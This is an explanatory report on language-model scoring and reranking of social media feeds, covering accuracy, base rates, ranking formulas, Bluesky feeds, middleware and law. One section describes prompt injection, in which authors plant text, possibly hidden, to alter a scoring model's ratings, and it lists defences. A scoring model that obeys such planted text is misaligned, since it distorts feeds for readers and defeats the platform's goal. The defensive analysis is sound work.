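Publishing the spread of human ratings alongside the average would help, because a post that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half rate 0 and half rate 6. A ranker could reasonably leave the second post where it is. An overall error rate doesn't show whether a model's errors fall more heavily on one party or social group.

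### Rare posts and false alarms

A model can be right about most posts but wrong about many of the ones it flags. In an illustrative set of 1,000 posts, 106 match the goal, the same share that Piccardi and colleagues' model labelled AAPA in their participants' feeds. The scoring model flags 88% of the matching posts (the recall figure from Ghasemian and colleagues) and 6% of the posts that don't match (an invented false-alarm rate).

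| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that match the goal | 93 | 13 | 106 |
| Posts that don't match | 54 | 840 | 894 |
| Total | 147 | 853 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 933 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but 54 of its 147 flags (37%) are wrong. Far more posts don't match than do, so even a low error rate among them produces many false alarms.

The problem gets worse as the targeted posts get rarer. If only 10 posts in 1,000 supported political violence, the same model would flag about 9 of them and 59 others. A platform that cares most about the rarest and most dangerous posts would need either a far lower false-alarm rate or people to check the flags.

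The starting figure of 106 is also uncertain because it is a model's count. If a model with these error rates had flagged 106 of 1,000 posts, about 56 of the 1,000 would match the goal. The model would have found 49 of those and flagged 57 other posts by mistake, so fewer than half of its flags would be right.

Kolluri and colleagues report an average recall of 89% over the 12 values they tested, but that figure needs a similar adjustment before it can describe an ordinary feed. Many values are rare on X, so they sensibly selected equal numbers of posts in which the model had labelled a value absent, weak and strong. In a hypothetical case, 17 of every 20 posts flagged as weak or strong really reflect the value, and so does 1 of every 10 labelled absent. In a balanced sample of 30 posts, the model would then find 17 and miss 1, a recall of 94%. In a feed of 1,000 posts where it flags 100,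 it would find 85 and miss 90, a recall of just under half.

How much these errors matter depends on how far a flagged post drops in the feed. A wrongly flagged post that drops a few places may still reach most of its readers, but one that drops several screens may reach almost none of them.

### Irony, images, languages and newer models

The posts in the tests were easier to score than those in a real feed. Before asking people to annotate posts, Kolluri and colleagues used a language model to remove any that were hard to follow or needed outside context. This was fair to the annotators, who couldn't look up in-jokes. But recognizing irony often requires knowing who is speaking and what happened recently, so the filter probably removed many of the posts that are hardest for a model to score.

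The sample ratings that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues publish include one for a post that accuses a champion swimmer of doping. The post quotes another that calls, apparently in jest, for taking away medals won through "biological advantages". GPT-4o gave the accusing post 2 out of 6 for interpersonal conformity, which the prompt defines as avoiding upsetting or harming other people. It is hard to see how the accusation reflects that value at all.

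A model can also misjudge a post if it misses the images or sound. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues send a post's pictures to the model along with its words, which helps with memes and screenshots. Ghasemian and colleagues reduce each video to a summary of its transcript. If a presenter reads out a conspiracy theory in a mocking voice, the summary may make them seem to believe it, unless their words also make the mockery clear.

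There is little evidence on how well the scoring works in languages other than English. Piccardi and colleagues trained their filter for political posts only on English posts, and the studies drew on American users or American politics. Language models are generally weaker in languages with less training text, and terms of abuse differ between countries. Before relying on the scores, a platform would need new human ratings for each language, and probably new definitions of factors such as partisan animosity for countries with many parties.

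Most of these checks used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models should make fewer plain reading mistakes. But a more capable model doesn't fix a badly written rule, and it may follow the rule more faithfully. On support for undemocratic practices, where the prompt treats emotion as partial support, GPT-4 matched Jia and colleagues' coders less often than the older GPT-3.5 did (72.5% against 81.5%). Disagreement between annotators also limits how closely any model can match them.

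Changing the model can also change the feed, even when the instructions stay the same. Ghasemian and colleagues tried the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, which anyone can download. When the prompt asked only for a good personal match, two of the three models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. The third did not, and it also declined most openly partisan requests, which suggests that its developer's safeguards were affecting the order. When the prompt explicitly asked the models to rank such videos lower, all three substantially reduced their prominence.

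This is a reason to state a goal outright instead of trusting a model's defaults. It also means that an accuracy figure applies only to the model and prompt tested, so a platform that replaces either should repeat the test.

Using one language model to check another is cheaper than hiring people, but the result depends on which model does the checking. Kolluri and colleagues gave three models pairs of feeds and asked which feed in each pair followed a user's chosen values. A Gemini 2.5 model picked the right feed 77% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

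### Authors who write for the score

All these accuracy figures come from posts by people who had no reason to care about the score. Jia and colleagues' Facebook posts date from January 2023, before their scoring model existed. Piccardi and colleagues' reranker ran in the browsers of 1,256 people who completed the study, too few to give anyone on X a reason to write for it. A platform that applied such scores to everybody would give people a reason to learn what raises them, and accuracy would probably fall.

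The simplest response for an author is to imitate the tone that scores well. An author who knows that insults and exclamation marks reduce a post's readership can remove them and keep the message. If a feed rewards "constructive" posts, as the Bluesky feed described earlier does, the author can end an attack with a polite question. Chatbots make this rewriting almost effortless.

If contempt no longer raised a post's rank, readers would see fewer insults, whatever the writers privately thought, and that would be a success. But more polite wording can leave a harmful proposal unchanged, as with a courteous call to close polling stations in the other party's districts. Sincere people who write roughly could also be ranked below professionals who have learned the style that scores well.

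Authors also game engagement-based ranking, which is why feeds contain so much bait. But to get more likes, they have to win them from readers or create fake accounts, while they can raise a score based only on text without any readers.

Authors can also include text aimed at the model and meant to change their post's rating, sometimes in a form that people are unlikely to notice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a scoring model receives both its instructions and the post as text, and doesn't always separate the two. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which Jia and colleagues cite, describes such attacks.

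The scoring format affects how many scores a manipulated post can distort. When a system scores ten posts in one request, text in one post might affect the ratings of the other nine. When a model orders a whole list, every candidate is in the same prompt, so one manipulated post could disturb the entire order. Scoring each post separately limits the effect to that post's own score, but Piccardi and colleagues grouped their posts to avoid making ten times as many requests.

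Developers have several partial defences. They can train models to put the operator's instructions above anything in the material being scored (an instruction hierarchy), and they can hire people to attack the system before release (red-teaming). Ghasemian and colleagues mention both as established methods for chatbots, but note that ranking carries a different risk because a ranker can repeatedly promote the same harmful item. The software around the model can reject any answer that isn't a number in the permitted range. This doesn't prevent false scores, but it stops a hostile post from making the system do anything else. A second model can rescore posts with suspiciously high scores, and people can check a random sample to see whether accuracy is slipping.

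A platform could also keep its instructions secret, making it harder for people to tailor their posts to the scoring. The researchers published their prompts, so outsiders can tell that a score of 2 for "support for undemocratic practices" may mean only that someone was upset.

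## Turning scores into a feed order

After a language model scores the posts, a ranking rule turns the scores into positions in the feed. Different rules can produce very different feeds from the same scores. The rule can move down only the posts whose scores pass a cut-off, sort every post by a weighted sum of its value scores, or combine those scores with predicted engagement.

### Pushing flagged posts down

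In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved AAPA posts and left the others in their original order. Each AAPA post dropped by

position × score × 10

places, where the score is the number of AAPA factors, from four to eight. A post in third place with four factors therefore dropped 120 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so few people would have scrolled far enough to reach the demoted post. The software didn't delete anything, but people in the treatment group saw 91.2% fewer AAPA posts than the control group, which is close to what deletion would have achieved.

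Because the formula multiplies by position, posts near the top drop the least. With four factors, a post in first place drops 40 places and a post in 20th drops 800, even though far more people would have seen the post in first place. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide by the same team (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), also describes a fixed drop, such as 100 places for every flagged post. It recommends that researchers record what people saw in place of the demoted posts, since the replacements may matter too.

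Jia and colleagues sorted all the posts in one of their mock feeds by total AAPA score, without a cut-off, and put the highest totals at the bottom. This uses the whole scale but ignores the reader's interests, so a dull post with a total of 8 ranks above a fascinating one with 9. In two other feeds, they kept the engagement order and either blurred antidemocratic posts behind a content warning or replaced them with pro-democratic ones.

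### Adding weighted value scores

Pushing posts down does little to help someone who wants to see more of something. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people ask for more or less of each of Schwartz's 19 values. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with those that share a motive next to each other and those that conflict on opposite sides. For example, achievement, which is about one's own success, is on the other side of the circle from caring, which is about the people one is devoted to.

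| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources (wealth), face (reputation) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others), humility | Openness to change |
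| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern (equality and justice), preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between groups.

The user gives each value a weight w from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the language model gives each post a rating v from 0 to 6 for each value. The post's score is

w · v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

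The software sorts the posts from the highest score to the lowest and leaves ties in X's original order.

Suppose a reader sets Caring to 1, Achievement to −1 and Tolerance to 0.5, and leaves the other 16 weights at 0.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a woman thanks neighbours of another faith for driving her to hospital | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 |
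| B: a manager announces record sales and thanks her team | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 − 5 + 0 = −3 |
| C: a writer defends the right of people he disagrees with to march | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 − 0 + 3 = 3 |

The new order is A, C, B.

The order of the feed depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so halving all three would halve every score and leave the order unchanged. A reader who moves only one slider can choose more or less of that value but not how much, because weights of 0.25 and 1 produce the same feed.

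Using a single slider also produces many ties, because most posts score 0 on any given value. If a reader only turns Achievement down, posts about success move down the feed and the rest stay in X's order, much as when software downranks flagged posts.

The formula does not use Schwartz's circle, so a reader can set both Achievement and Caring to 1 even though the theory treats them as conflicting. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that people tended to give similar weights to neighbouring values, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between the distance between two values and the product of their weights averaged only −0.15. Taken literally, the paper's distance formula also gives opposite values the lowest number, so a negative correlation would mean the reverse of what the researchers conclude.

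### Blending values with predicted engagement

A weighted sum of values leaves out whether the reader will find a post interesting. A platform could add predicted engagement e, multiplied by a weight λ:

total = w · v + λe

Suppose the engagement scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 2 for post A, 9 for B and 7 for C.

| λ | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −3 | 3 | A, C, B |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 10 | C, A, B |
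| 2 | 11 | 15 | 17 | C, B, A |
| 4 | 15 | 33 | 31 | B, C, A |

At λ = 4, the posts are in the order that engagement alone would give, so the manager's sales record is at the top even though the reader still has Achievement at −1.

Equal weights, the default on the Bluesky feed MySky, don't guarantee equal influence, because the score that varies more from post to post has more effect on the order. The same engagement weight can also affect two readers differently. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's predicted chance of a like and how often the viewer has liked posts in the past. Suppose one reader's predictions range from 10% to 30% and another's from 1% to 3%. With the same weights, engagement has ten times as much influence on the first reader's feed. Instagram's engineers separate the viewer's usual tendency to like posts from what a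 particular post adds to the prediction, and give the second part its own weight.

Platforms already blend scores for qualities such as informativeness and toxicity into their feed rankings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Many participants had found that higher-quality posts tended to have lower predicted engagement, so raising the weight on quality usually reduces engagement at first. They also said the best weights were hard to estimate.

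Short tests can miss the long-term effect of a ranking change on how much people use a platform. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and begun to rise. When Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments to decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, so a platform could easily reject a change that would have increased use in the long run. These cases concern clickbait and tabloid content, though, and a weight on tolerance may not have the same long-term benefit.

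Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left engagement out of their formula. They found it unnecessary because all the posts they ranked came from X's "For You" feed, which had already filtered them by engagement.

### Can people recognize a feed ranked by their values?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their rule in two experiments. In March 2025, 141 American X users answered a 57-question survey that measures how much a person prioritizes each of the 19 values. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's "For You" feed. Participants then completed four rounds, each for a different value that ranked near the top of their survey results. In each round, they saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, drawn from the same set of about 270 posts. One feed showed the 20 posts that X ranked highest, and the other showed the 20 that ranked highest for that value. Participants said which feed contained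 more content reflecting the value.

Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they recognized the value in about 52% of rounds.

Recognition varied widely between values. It was 100% for dominance, though over only four rounds, 89.7% for caring over 39 rounds, and 62.0% for self-directed actions over 71. Interpersonal conformity was lowest, at 47.1%, no better than guessing. Some values are harder to grasp from a short definition. Poor scoring may also have contributed, as when GPT-4o found interpersonal conformity in the doping accusation.

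X's own order may also have made some values harder to recognize, because ranking by a value that is already prominent changes the feed less. In the second experiment, the researchers measured how strongly each value appeared in X's feeds, giving more weight to posts near the top. Hedonism and stimulation were the strongest, and participants in the first experiment recognized them in only 69.2% and 66.7% of rounds.

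In the second experiment (July 2025), 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change as they moved them. Depending on their group, they could adjust up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Then, in four rounds with new posts, they tried to tell the feed that used their settings from X's feed.

People were right 63.4% of the time overall, with 72.6% for those who changed one slider and 61.5% for those who changed more than one. After the same correction for guessing, real recognition was about 45% of rounds with one slider changed and 23% with more than one. This comparison was exploratory, but the difference was statistically significant. Recognition didn't fall significantly further as people changed more sliders.

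The drop probably occurred because people had to keep several values in mind at once. The posts in a mixed feed may also have little in common. One may rank high for caring and the next for tolerance, so no single theme stands out in 20 posts.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 69 other people, using randomly shuffled posts as the alternative to the value-ranked feed. With all 19 sliders available, recognition was 69.4%, compared with 61.0% when the alternative was X's order. The researchers suggest that X's order may already slightly reflect users' values, which would make it harder to tell apart from the value-ranked feed.

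They also compared the two orders directly for the 47 people who could use every slider, which gave 188 feeds. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of posts appear in the same order in both feeds. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 when there is no relationship. The mean was 0.06, so the two orders matched on about 53% of pairs, ignoring ties. Individual results ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

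Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A low tau can't show this, because tau measures only how much the order changed, and shuffling the posts at random would also produce a tau near 0. The recognition tests are better evidence that the order changed in the direction people asked for.

Someone may correctly identify the caring feed but find it tedious to read. The experiments didn't measure which feed people preferred, and each lasted a single session, so they don't show whether anyone would keep using the sliders. The researchers didn't test a simpler scorer either. A program that promoted every post containing "thank you" might also produce a feed that people recognize as caring, so the results don't show that the task needs a language model.

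People may also use the sliders for purposes other than expressing their values. On average, participants' weights correlated at 0.39 with their survey answers, so their settings only partly matched their personal values. In separate interviews with 13 people, one raised Achievement to see more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but lowered its weight because they expected Twitter users to amplify the worst of the discussion.

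### What a weighted sum can't express

Suppose a reader wants posts that combine caring with tolerance, and prefers a post with 3 on both to a post with 6 on one and 0 on the other. If the weights are a for caring and b for tolerance, the combined post scores 3a + 3b, the purely caring post 6a and the purely tolerant post 6b. The combined post ranks above the caring one only if b is greater than a, and above the tolerant one only if a is greater than b, so no pair of weights can rank it above both.

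Multiplying the two ratings would work, since 3 × 3 is 9 and 6 × 0 is 0. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention that people also can't use their sliders to ask for content about caring and societal security only in political posts. They suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language or combine values with "and" and "or", but warn that more complex rules are harder to interpret.

Adding scores together can also let good and bad qualities cancel out. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X. One took a post's average score for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and subtracted its average for others such as insults and moral outrage. If a well-argued but insulting post averages 0.7 on the good qualities and 0.6 on the bad, its final score is 0.1. A bland weather report that averages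 0.1 on the good qualities and 0 on the bad gets the same score. A platform that doesn't want insults near the top, however good the argument, would need to push insulting posts down first and then rank the rest.

Sums with mostly positive weights also favour posts that express many values at once. In the second experiment, the average strength of all 19 values rose after reranking, including values users had not singled out. A notice about roadworks may be more useful than any of these posts, but it has a 0 on every value, so its total is 0 and it ranks below them.

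### The limit set by candidate posts

A reader may set Achievement to 1 when none of the available posts express it. Every post then scores 0, and the tied posts stay in X's order. The browser extensions in these experiments could reorder only posts that X had already selected. Piccardi and colleagues had 35 posts to work with at a time, five of them advertisements.

A platform has far more posts to choose from, but its own final ranking has the same problem on a larger scale. Before its final ranking, LinkedIn scores tens of thousands of posts per request on predicted clicks, long viewing, and likes, comments or shares, according to *Connected Content Retriever* (2026). Instagram's late-stage ranking scores only a few hundred posts. If a platform applies value scores only at the end, earlier stages may already have removed a thoughtful post that few people would click on.

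The limit matters most when the goal is to show more of something. Piccardi and colleagues could reduce AAPA using the posts already in a participant's feed, but to increase it in a parallel experiment, they borrowed posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. Stray and colleagues also brought in posts from outside the feed for three of their five rankers. One replaced posts on political or social issues with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Another recommended posts that challenge political stereotypes, and a third added stories from 95 news sources.

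Platforms could instead use value scores when they first select candidate posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect this would change feeds more. Running a language model on tens of thousands of posts for every request would be far too slow. LinkedIn, for example, allows about 120 milliseconds for its early scoring. But a platform could rate each post once, when its author publishes it, and store the ratings for later requests.

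## Where a reranker can run: browser extensions, platforms and Bluesky

A reranker needs access to posts and a way to show them to the reader in a new order. Platforms have both, but outside researchers usually have neither, so many have used browser extensions, which alter a web page after the platform has sent it. Outsiders have another option on Bluesky, where anyone can run a feed that the official app will display.

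### Through a browser extension

When a participant in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment opened the "For You" page, X chose and ordered a batch of posts as usual. A browser extension intercepted the batch and sent it to the researchers' server, which scored the posts and returned a new order for the browser to display. This repeated as the participant scrolled.

The control group had the same three-second delay when first opening the feed, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups. The delay would matter more in a commercial product, because its users wouldn't be paid $20 to complete a study.

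Phones are a bigger obstacle because their operating systems keep apps separate, so an outside program can't rearrange the posts inside the X app. Piccardi and colleagues supported only Chrome and Edge on desktop computers, and they asked participants to use X only through its website during the experiment. On one of their two recruitment platforms, 4,293 people began the screening task but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others had phones or unsupported browsers. On the other platform, where the researchers could invite only desktop users, 1,036 of 1,333 people did.

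An extension also has to find the posts in whatever X sends to the browser. A routine redesign can therefore break the extension, and X could change the format on purpose to block it.

Even a working extension receives only the posts left after X's own selection. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walk-through of X's ranking system, describes a request in which X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps the 50 with the best scores and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, in case checks after the ranking remove some posts. The extension doesn't receive X's engagement predictions either, so it can't blend them with its own scores.

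### Through a custom feed on Bluesky

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of rules that lets separately run services share the same posts and accounts. Each new post goes into a stream that anyone can read. A custom feed is an outside service that reads this stream and stores the posts it may later show.

When a reader opens the feed, Bluesky's server requests posts from the outside service and identifies the reader. The service returns an ordered list of post identifiers. Bluesky's server then looks up the text, pictures and like counts, removes posts from accounts the reader has blocked, and sends the result to the app. The feed works on phones and computers, and the operator doesn't need Bluesky's permission for each change to the ranking.

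The outside service has the posts before anyone opens the feed, so a language model can score them in advance and the reader doesn't have to wait. The service can also choose from every public post on the network, though Bluesky's app can still hide some of the posts it chooses. The website of one popular feed, For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, has a page where users can see which recommended posts their app filtered out.

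Running a feed used to require programming skills and a server that never went offline. SkyFeed and Graze removed most of that work by running the servers and letting people assemble feeds from ready-made filters. SkyFeed's maker told Bluesky's developer blog that he wanted to let as many people as possible build feeds. He argued that no algorithm or AI could match the suggestions of enthusiasts who build feeds for their own niche interests.

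In *Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts*, Wang and Singhal (2026) monitored 5,000 custom Bluesky feeds from June 30 to July 6, 2026, checking the top 50 posts in each about once an hour. They found that 3,079 feeds returned at least one post that they had collected that week. The other 1,921 may not all be abandoned, since a feed could show only older posts or work only when it can identify the reader. Over two test days, about 9% of new posts reached the top 50 of at least one monitored feed within 24 hours.

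Wang and Singhal also tried to predict which feeds would show a new post. A simple program that only checked which feeds had shown the author before found about 41% of the right feeds in its first ten guesses. One that always guessed the busiest feeds found 1.5%. This suggests that many custom feeds select posts by particular authors or on narrow subjects, which can be done without a language model.

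### MySky and the cost of reading every post

MySky, formerly GreenEarth, is closer to a large platform's ranker. Stray's September 2026 account for AT Protocol describes it as a series of separate programs. Candidate generators each select a few hundred posts, and signal generators score them. Another program combines the scores, and a final one keeps any one author or topic from dominating the feed.

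Users can see and change the settings for each stage. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a panel where 30% of candidates come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also adjust sliders for politics, engagement and constructiveness, the last two of which start out equal. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows how each component affected a post's position.

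*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that an angry post can count as constructive if the conflict helps people relate across a difference and doesn't just provoke more reactions.

MySky's engagement predictor is a conventional model that matches a vector for the user with a vector for the post. In September, Stray said a language model that would score posts against a user's own prompt was "coming soon". Stray's October 19 overview of the project, *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026), doesn't mention the language model, so it had probably not launched by then.

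The code is free, but Stray warns that running all of it costs thousands of dollars a month, because the system has to collect, analyze and index every public post as it appears. He recommends that most developers use MySky's servers instead.

A simpler feed can be far cheaper. For You, which is unrelated to X's feed of the same name, finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they have liked, without analyzing what the posts mean. The programmer Simon Willison reports that about 72,000 people use it and that it runs on a gaming PC in its developer's living room. The PC stores 90 days of data. Running the feed costs $30 a month: $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server and $3 for domain names.

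Adding a language model would cost more, and the increase depends on whether readers share a goal. Wang and Singhal's two test days had about 3.3 million posts each. The following assumptions are invented for illustration: scoring a post takes 500 tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge), a million tokens cost 10 cents, and each of 60,000 readers opens the feed once a day and needs 300 posts scored.

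| | One goal shared by all readers | A different goal for each reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scores needed per day | 3.3 million | 18 million |
| Tokens per day | 1.65 billion | 9 billion |
| Cost per month | About $5,000 | $27,000 |
| Cost with twice as many readers | The same | Twice as much |

When readers share a goal, the service can store each post's score and reuse it, so adding readers doesn't raise the cost of scoring. But a score made for one reader's own goal is usually no use to another. The service could save money by having a cheaper model discard obvious mismatches first, but that model would also discard some relevant posts that only the language model would have recognized.

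### Language models inside X and Meta

A platform has the posts, the engagement predictions and the app, so it could add value scores without these workarounds. X and Meta both say they use large language model technology in ranking, but they use it differently.

X's ranker, Phoenix, uses a record of what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how they will react to each candidate post. X calls it "Grok-based", which is easy to misread because Grok is also the name of a chatbot. Both use a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how the items in a sequence relate to one another, but the chatbot's transformer learns to predict the next fragment of text. According to X (2026), its engineers took Phoenix's basic design from Grok-1, an early version of the chatbot's model, and gave it custom inputs suited to recommendation.

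Phoenix therefore still ranks posts by engagement. It has no way to take an instruction such as "show less contempt for political opponents". X says it removed every hand-designed feature and now relies on the transformer to learn what matters from users' histories. A more powerful transformer may predict more accurately that a reader will reply to an insult, but somebody still has to decide whether that reply should raise the insult's ranking.

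X uses Grok to read posts elsewhere in its system. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X published much more of its code in August 2026 but withheld the parts that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said publishing them would help people evade the rules. It also began letting some users check whether labels on their posts or accounts limit their visibility. X could presumably use the same kind of model to rate hostility in permitted posts and use those ratings in ranking.

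Outsiders can check some of this. X let external researchers train and run the Phoenix scoring system before the August release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their success shows that the published system works. It doesn't prove that X runs the same version and settings on its own servers, though a senior X executive said it does. The published code also goes out of date quickly. According to PPC Land (2026), Elon Musk promised in January to release the code again every four weeks, with notes on the changes. Major updates followed in May and August.

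Meta announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that Facebook users could describe in writing what they wanted more or less of, and that their recommendations would adjust within the same session. It said the ranking system combines this text with all its existing data on what the user enjoys.

Meta doesn't explain how the language model fits into the ranking. The model might check whether each candidate post meets the request. Or it might only convert the request, such as "more woodworking, fewer celebrities", into a list of topics for a conventional ranker. The second method would run the model once per request instead of once per post, but it would work only for qualities that the ranker already measures. It could easily handle a request about woodworking, but it could handle one about contempt for opponents only if Meta had built a measure of contempt.

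Either way, Meta decides which requests to accept. Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* reports that Instagram's version of the feature rejected "posts from people I follow" as an interest and refused a request for fewer ads. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) says users can influence their recommendations, but Facebook's ranking system still determines what they see.

### The case for middleware

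Middleware is third-party software that selects, orders or filters posts between a platform and its users. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed it in 2020 as a way to reduce the power of a few large platforms over political debate. Users would choose among competing firms to filter and rank what they see, and governments would not have to regulate speech or break up the platforms.

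Middleware is one answer to Bernstein and colleagues' question of who should choose a feed's values. If every ranking favours some values, as DiResta and Kramer also argue, middleware could at least let users choose among several and leave one they dislike without losing their friends and followers. It also lets people try rankings that a platform has little reason to test. Stray hopes other developers will copy MySky and wants at least one widely used algorithm to be open for anyone to study.

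Funding an outside ranker is difficult because its operator pays to process posts while the platform keeps the advertising income. For You offers extra features to supporters, and Graze lets feed operators run advertisements. An operator who depends on advertising would soon have the same reason as the platforms to keep people scrolling.

Few Bluesky users have switched to MySky so far. Observer's *Bluesky’s Former CEO Jay Graber Unveils Her First Product* (2026) reports that Bluesky has 43 million users, and MySky's 60,000 daily users are about 0.14% of them. The share of active users must be higher, since many accounts are dormant, but it is still small for a network that makes switching easy. DiResta and Kramer point to the "tremendous power in default settings". Defaults also matter within MySky, where a user who never opens the panel gets the makers' balance between engagement and constructiveness.

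Low uptake matters more for a societal goal than for a personal one. Someone who installs a better music feed gets the whole benefit even if few others do, but a feed meant to reduce partisan hostility needs to reach hostile people, who may be the least likely to choose it. Kalra's experiment in India avoided this problem by changing people's feeds without asking them to pick a new one.

Middleware can also expose other people's data. To reorder a feed, a browser extension has to read it, including posts that friends may have shared with only a few people. It may then send those posts to its own server and to the company that runs the language model. The friends haven't agreed to this, even if the reader has. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar, raised this problem in 2021. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an app collected data about its users' Facebook friends in much the same way.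 Bluesky posts are already public, which reduces the risk, but a feed's operator can still record who reads what. The For You feed, for example, offers users statistics on the posts they have viewed.

Critics also worry that people would choose feeds that favor their own side and stop seeing what others are reading. The technology allows this. Piccardi and colleagues used the same scores to build one reranker that reduced partisan hostility and another that increased it. But engagement-based ranking already gives each person a different feed. Middleware would make the differences more deliberate, and whether it would make them larger probably depends on what most people chose. So few people use middleware that there is little evidence either way.

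### Law and terms of service

MySky's makers want to expand to other platforms, which would require either the platform's cooperation or a browser extension. X's terms forbid scraping (collecting data automatically) without the company's written consent, and Meta's terms contain a similar rule. It is less clear how such rules apply to an extension that rearranges posts a user has already received.

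Meta has enforced its terms against an extension before. In 2021, Facebook banned the developer Louis Barclay and threatened legal action over Unfollow Everything, an extension that emptied users' feeds by unfollowing all their friends and pages. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor who wanted to release a similar tool, sued Meta in 2024. He argued that Section 230, the US law best known for shielding websites from liability for users' posts, also protects people who make tools for filtering content. A judge dismissed the case that November without deciding that question, partly because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool.

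Other US rulings help only a little. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't violate the main federal anti-hacking law. But a personal feed is behind a login, and a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

A law that forced platforms to accept outside rankers could also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and orders posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. A platform that ranks by a written value might therefore have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks only by predicted clicks.

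EU law gives users more choice, but mostly among the platform's own options. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They don't have to display a ranking made by somebody else. The Digital Markets Act requires designated "gatekeepers", including Meta, to let users access their data continuously and pass it to other companies. Its rules on connecting rival services cover messaging but not social feeds. EU data protection law also applies to services that score named people's posts, with extra safeguards for data that reveal political opinions.

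Researchers have stronger rights than commercial middleware companies. The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers access to publicly available data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, but this doesn't include a right to replace a feed's ranking. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. It objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data.

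## Who writes the instructions: researchers, platforms or users

Someone has to write a reranker's value specification, the statement of what the feed should show more or less of. Researchers wrote most of the specifications described so far. Platforms can write their own or accept written requests, and several new tools leave the writing to users.

Researchers are good at defining a concept so that different people apply it consistently. But the people whose feeds are changed didn't choose the researchers' goal, and even careful researchers add untested rules, as Jia and colleagues did when they counted emotion as a sign of antidemocratic attitudes. A platform can test its wording on millions of people, but it has a financial reason to drop any goal that reduces use, as Facebook did with posts its users considered "bad for the world". Users know best what they enjoy reading, but most have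 never had to describe it precisely, and they have little reason to think about how their feeds affect other people.

Platforms and users can also share the job, as they do with Facebook's written requests. If someone asks for less celebrity gossip but keeps opening it, the ranking has to favour either the request or the clicks, and Meta hasn't explained which counts for more.

### Choosing from a list of values

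Kolluri and colleagues tested whether people do better with a long list of values than with a short one. Their browser extension, Alexandria, first shows five of its 78 values, chosen to represent the range. For each one, the user can ask for more, ask for less or ignore it. The extension then suggests ten values similar to the user's choices. After that, the user can browse the whole list and set a slider for any value. A small OpenAI model rates about 70 posts on the chosen values, and the reordered feed appears in five to ten seconds.

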